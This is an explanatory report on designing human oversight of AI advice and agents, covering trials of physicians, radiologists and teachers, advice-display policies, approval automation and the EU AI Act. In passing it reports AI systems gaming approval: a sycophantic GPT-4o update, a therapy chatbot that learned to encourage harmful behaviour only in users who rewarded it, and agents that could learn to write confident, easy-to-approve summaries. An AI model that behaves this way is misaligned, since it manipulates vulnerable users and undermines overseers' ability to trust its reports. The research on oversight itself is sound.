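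In a staged release, a developer gives the AI to a small share of users, watches for problems and then expands access. This can reach far more people than a trial. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions with a public symptom checker over 28 weeks. A group that made up 1% of those sessions would have about 1,170. If no harm were seen in any of them, the group's true rate of harm would probably be below about 0.26% per session. But the records contain what users said they intended to do next, not what happened to their health. Users also chose between an older questionnaire and a newer chatbot, so a difference between the two could come from differences between the people who chose them.

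A staged release therefore works only if the developer measures the right outcome, and OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not measure it. Someone also has to notice and report the harm. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm in one of every 10,000 conversations. A developer who learned of every case would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If people reported only a tenth of the cases, the developer would need about 300,000 conversations, and the chatbot would have harmed about 30 people by then.

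## Which designs make a system safer across different users?

Once tests show that an AI misleads some of its users, a developer can change when people see its advice, how the AI explains it, which cases it covers, or which decisions people make. Most of these changes affect how likely a user is to accept correct advice as well as wrong advice, so the same design can help one user and harm another.

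### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing usually has people answer before they see the AI's advice. This should lead them to compare the two answers instead of anchoring, which means starting from the AI's answer and adjusting it too little.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians should consult an AI before or after answering. The trial included 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse written cases, compare its conclusions with the physician's and criticise both. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources such as search engines, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (95%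 confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Part of the reason may be that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians who answered first, an order meant to keep their judgment independent, pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not reliably prevent this. A developer could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse the case in a separate conversation before it receives the physician's answers.

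A short calculation helps explain why this remedy works in some studies and not in others. Let h be the person's accuracy without help and p the AI's. Suppose that answering first makes people 20 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. They lose some cases in which only the AI was right and save some in which only they were right. The net change in accuracy is

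0.2 × (h − p)

With an AI that is 87% accurate, answering before seeing its advice would lower the final accuracy of someone who is right 75% of the time on their own by 2.4 percentage points, and of someone who is right 50% of the time by 7.4 points. It would raise the accuracy of an expert who is right 95% of the time by 1.6 points. A rule that only makes people more stubborn therefore helps those who are more accurate than the AI and harms everyone else, unless accepting wrong advice does much more damage than rejecting right advice.

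Cognitive forcing could help everyone if it made people better at telling right advice from wrong, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI ended up always wrong, so just sticking to a first answer should have helped, yet the physicians who answered first did no better. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference between answering first and seeing the AI's advice first. Everett and colleagues' trial is a weak test of over-reliance because the AI was usually right. When physicians who had answered first then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

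Some people will also skip the step. Six of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group did not always follow the procedure. Some, for instance, pasted in the case without their own answers. This happened in a one-hour session with a member of the research team present, so physicians in a busy clinic would probably skip the step more often.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation can help people catch an error if it gives them something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three formats in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

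| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | AI's own accuracy | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was correct. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. They say step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the AI's mistakes.

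The figures support the warning about lists better than the claim about reasoning. Physicians who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did 7.2 points better than that group partly because they got better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on one more case out of 20. If physicians get about 90% of cases right when the AI is right, that one case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although it still had one in a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's correctness.

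Lay people may not benefit from the same format. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, written explanations made wrong advice more harmful to people with no medical training. Radiologists, however, could compare the reasoning with what they knew, and specialists working on cases in their own field gained about 13 points compared with using no AI. Developers cannot choose the best format by asking users which they like, since the radiologists found all three about equally helpful.

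### Showing advice only when it should help

If advice helps on some cases and harms on others, software could show it only on the cases where it helps. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for deciding when an AI should make a decision itself and when it should assist a person. The method needs only a few measurable quantities and does not assume a particular theory of how people think. In the paper's online fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. This reduced effort can do the most harm when the AI is confident but wrong.

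Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained software to make the choice case by case. They define the value of showing advice on a case x as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the chance that a person gets the case wrong without the advice and r₁ the chance that they get it wrong with it. The best policy shows advice where this value is highest and never where it is negative. Nobody can observe one person deciding the same case for the first time both with and without advice, so the researchers had different people judge each case under the two conditions and trained models to predict both error rates.

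Using a learned policy to choose when to show advice differs from the common rule of showing it on hard cases, where the advice may do harm if the case is hard for the AI too. In data on 1,000 emails that people had to classify as genuine or fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. Showing advice on no more than about 30% of the emails, chosen by the policy, raised accuracy to about 81%. When the researchers let the policy show advice more often, its estimates were too optimistic for some of the extra emails, and accuracy fell to slightly below the level without advice. On blurred or noisy photographs, advice helped in most cases, raising accuracy from 77% to 85%, so the policy had less room to improve on always showing it and reached about 86%.

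Giacchetta and colleagues then compared the policy with people's own choices in two experiments with 545 participants. Some participants decided when to ask for advice, and others saw it when the policy chose. On photographs, participants were right more often when the policy chose (80% against 77%). On emails, there was no significant difference (82% against 83%). Participants followed 96% of the email advice they had asked for but only 85% of the advice they had not. The way the advice was delivered may not have caused this gap, because people who ask for advice may already be readier to take it. If participants had always followed the advice that the policy showed them, they would have been right on 85% of emails instead of 82%.

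The policy is fitted to the average user. Suppose advice on one kind of email raises novices' accuracy by ten points and lowers experts' accuracy by five. If 70% of users are novices, the average benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points, so the software shows the advice to everyone, including the experts it harms. The method also assumes that a person's response depends only on what they see in the current case. If users learn that advice appears when they are likely to be wrong, they may start to treat its absence as a sign that they are right.

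### Adapting to the individual

A system could avoid harming those experts by learning how each user responds. To do this properly, it would have to record the user's first answer, the AI's advice, the user's final answer and the correct answer. Measuring one doctor's over-reliance precisely takes over a thousand ordinary cases, so an adaptive system would have to act on much less data.

Bayes' rule makes better use of a few cases by combining them with the group's average, which counts as S earlier cases:

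S = m(1 − m)/v − 1

Here m is the average rate at which the group accepts wrong advice, and v is the variance of the true rate between people, so S is large when people are alike. Suppose the average is 30% and individuals typically differ from it by 10 points (v = 0.01), which makes S = 20. The average then counts as much as 20 cases in which the person accepted wrong advice six times. If a doctor accepts wrong advice in four of five new cases, the observed rate is 80%, but the estimate rises only to (6 + 4)/(20 + 5) = 40%. The estimate moves slowly because five cases are weak evidence, so the system will also be slow to recognise someone who really is unusual.

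Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several signs that a person is no longer paying attention to an AI agent's work. The person may spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. An employer could plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Planted errors give the most direct evidence, because a faster review can also mean that the person has become more skilled. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer could use them to judge staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that reviews are timed can wait before clicking.

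Because software can misclassify users, adding protection for those who seem easily misled is safer than removing it for those who don't. Suppose that 20 of 100 users are easily misled, and that software correctly flags 16 of them but also flags eight of the other 80. If the developer adds a check for the 24 flagged users, 16 people gain protection, eight lose some time, and the four whom the software missed are no worse off than before. If the developer instead removes an existing check for the 76 unflagged users, those four lose the protection they had.

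A label that fits a user can also become inaccurate within the same day. Pathologists relied on an AI more when they had only ten seconds per image, so a system might work better if it responds to time pressure rather than to a fixed profile of the person.

Information about who is easily misled can also be used to mislead them. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. Developers who profile users to protect them can reduce this risk by keeping the profiles out of the data used to train the AI to win approval.

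### A guarantee that holds while users change

All the methods above rely on measurements that can go out of date as users gain experience or new users arrive. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that adjusts after every case and does not need to predict how people behave.

In each round of a conversation, the person lists the answers they consider possible, and the AI replies with a list of its own. The algorithm controls two kinds of error in the AI's list:

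- **Counterfactual harm:** the person's list contains the right answer and the AI's list leaves it out. This could lead the person to abandon a correct idea.
- **A failure of complementarity:** the person's final list lacks the right answer and so does the AI's. The AI then adds nothing where the person most needed help.

Users or developers can define both errors differently, for example by counting harm only if the person had listed the right answer twice in a row.

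The AI first gives each possible answer a score, which in the experiments was 1 minus its estimated probability. It includes an answer from the person's list if the score is no higher than a threshold τ, and any other answer if the score is no higher than a second threshold, λ. With τ = 0.9 and λ = 0.6, it keeps the person's answers if it considers them at least 10% likely and adds new ones if it considers them at least 40% likely. When the truth becomes known after a case, the algorithm updates the first threshold:

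τ_new = max(0, τ + η(E − ε))

E is 1 if the AI's list caused counterfactual harm in that case and 0 otherwise, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and η is the step size. The update for λ has the same form, with its own error and its own target, δ.

With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, one harmful omission raises τ by 0.0475, and each case without one lowers it by 0.0025. It takes 19 cases without harm to cancel one with it, which is how the algorithm steers toward one error in 20. Errors cannot go on accumulating, because no score is above 1. Once τ reaches 1, the AI includes everything on the person's list and cannot cause this kind of harm. It follows that τ never exceeds 1 + η, and that the average error over the first T cases is at most

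ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

This guarantee holds whatever the users do, even if they change their habits partway through. The limit is loose at first but tightens with more cases. With the values above, it is 26% after 100 cases, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000.

Noorani and colleagues tested the algorithm with 50 people who estimated how many shapes were in a picture shown for one second. Across 1,000 interactions, the error rates settled near their targets. In one version, people who had the right answer on their list abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's list also contained it and 35.3% of the time when it did not. The pictures the AI gets wrong may be harder for people too, which could explain part of that gap. But participants were randomly assigned to versions with different targets, and those whose AI was allowed more harm abandoned right answers more often.

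The guarantee covers only the AI's lists, not the person's decision. The AI could meet both targets by listing every possible answer, which would do no harm but wouldn't help the person. The algorithm also doesn't control the text of the conversation, so a chatbot could include the right answer in its list and then argue against it. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers and must be given the correct one after every case, so it can't be used for most conversations with a chatbot or for many medical decisions.

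The algorithm's guarantee applies only to the average across all users, which is its most important limit when users differ. If 90% of cases come from users who are harmed 2% of the time and 10% from users who are harmed 32% of the time, the average is exactly 5% and the guarantee still holds. A developer could run a separate copy of the algorithm for each group, but would have to know in advance which groups to separate. A group that supplies 1% of cases would also need 100,000 cases in total before its own copy had processed 1,000.

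### Automating routine approvals

Asking people to check less can also make their checking more reliable. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. If software handles the clear cases, people can focus on the rest.

The benefit depends on how rare danger is among the cases people see. If one of 1,000 prompts contains a dangerous command and each prompt takes ten seconds to read, a user needs about 2.8 hours to read them all. If an automated check handles 980 of them and passes on 20, including the dangerous one, the user needs only 200 seconds. The user also has a much better reason to stay alert, because one prompt in 20 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

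Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining such checks with batch review and with rules, set in advance, for what an agent may do without approval. In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together, so the user can judge related actions as a whole. This suits file edits, which the user can undo, but it comes too late for a payment or a database deletion, so those actions still need approval beforehand.

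*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's context did. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The paper concludes that, unless a designer can correct those mistakes, the best system usually gives a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

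Automating a decision removes the person's mistakes, but also their chance to catch the AI's. Suppose an AI is right in 98% of the cases where it is confident, but in only 85% of such cases in a group that makes up 5% of patients. If a hospital automated all confident cases, its overall record would be good, but 15% of the automated decisions for that group would be wrong and nobody would review them. Before automating any decisions, the hospital would have to check how often the AI is right when it is confident, separately for each group.

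The users most likely to be worse off are careful reviewers, who caught things the automated check misses, and beginners. A beginner who sees only the doubtful cases has to make the hardest decisions without any easy ones to learn from. This is Bainbridge's old objection to automation, and the usual answer is regular practice on ordinary cases without the AI.

### What EU law expects of designers

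The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these design choices. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that mark exams, sort job applications or assess credit. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty concerning people's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, with due regard to the knowledge, experience, education and training that can be expected of the deployer |
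| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 15 | Provider | In systems that keep learning after release, reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs ("feedback loops") |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

None of these duties applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and employment, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

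One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that its system complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for what counts as enough protection against automation bias. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly bought time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

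The Act does not impose these duties on most of the products in which researchers have measured sycophancy and approval fatigue, because a general chatbot or coding agent is usually not a high-risk system. Article 15 addresses systems that keep learning while in use, but it is less clear whether it also covers a model that stays fixed until the developer retrains it on users' reactions and releases a new version.

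### Would a competent, informed overseer catch the errors?

Articles 14 and 26 assume that people will correct an AI's mistakes if they have the right skills, know about automation bias and have the power to overrule the AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested a similar assumption with 1,339 Greek teachers.

Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were right. Some teachers saw an answer with four parts right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh, while the others saw an answer with one part right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Teachers then gave their own mark, and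 the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they believed it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger error after adjustment, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

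The label mattered less than the teachers' general failure to correct the suggested mark. Even when the harsh suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, their marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one, although the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. Anchoring on the suggestion could explain this, but no group graded without one, so some teachers may have had different standards. If anchoring is the main cause, warning teachers about automation bias would address the smaller part of the problem, and hiding the suggested mark until they have graded the exercise might address more.

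The results also cast doubt on choosing the most qualified or technically confident staff to oversee an AI. The AI label had a clear effect among teachers with a postgraduate degree (0.44 points) and among those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49 points), but no significant effect among teachers with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing the groups, because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Even so, the experiment gives no support for choosing overseers this way.

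Scepticism did not protect the teachers either. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade and had ethical doubts about it, but they still left more of its harsh error in place. Article 14 asks designers to support awareness of risk, but people can evidently be aware of a risk and not act on it. The teachers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they had only one exercise each, no pupil's future depended on their answer, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. But they also had the correct answers in front of them, which few people who oversee an AI have.

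An employer who planted errors to test overseers would need to include both marks that are too harsh and marks that are too lenient. A test with only lenient marks would not have revealed the problem that Goulas and colleagues found.

### Who should carry the burden?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and policymakers call for human oversight but leave nearly all the work to users. Developers tell users to double-check a product's output without giving them a workable way to do it. The user of an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions, judge whether those actions are safe and keep track of a long plan, all at the agent's pace. Frameworks such as the AI Act list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can do it at every decision.

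Mitchell and colleagues add, following Bainbridge, that supervising automation makes people worse at supervising it. If developers treat tired users' approvals as evidence of success and train an agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. They therefore want developers to design systems with the overseer's limited attention in mind, and employers to provide training, breaks and rotation between tasks, and to avoid targets that reward quick approval.

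This argument has good evidence for approval fatigue and for the risk of training on users' approval. It is less certain that using AI damages the skills needed for oversight, since the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss. Mitchell and colleagues also rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measured how many errors people caught. They propose a well-organised list of remedies but do not test whether these work together or for whom.

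The strongest objection to designing systems around human monitoring is that people monitor poorly however well designers support them, so developers should build systems that need less monitoring. Automated checks are not subject to fatigue, and limits on what an agent can do work whether or not anyone is watching. The effort of keeping a reviewer alert through hundreds of prompts might prevent more harm if it went into these safeguards instead.

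Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since their own list includes automated checks and limits. They answer that no current system is reliable enough to do without people, and that better tools cannot make up for long shifts or an overseer who does not know the subject. The argument for relying on automation is convincing for routine commands, where the danger is similar for everyone and software already detects it better than people do. It is weaker where the right action depends on what the user wants. A check can detect a command that deletes files, but it may have no information about whether this user still needs them. People also seem to have more to contribute in such cases, since users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

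The developer decides how many approvals a product requires, what each one shows and whether the user can undo the action afterwards. Users and employers know things a developer cannot, such as how experienced a reviewer is or how many hours they have worked. But someone who uses an agent privately has no employer to arrange training or breaks and is not a deployer under the AI Act, so they depend almost entirely on the developer's choices.
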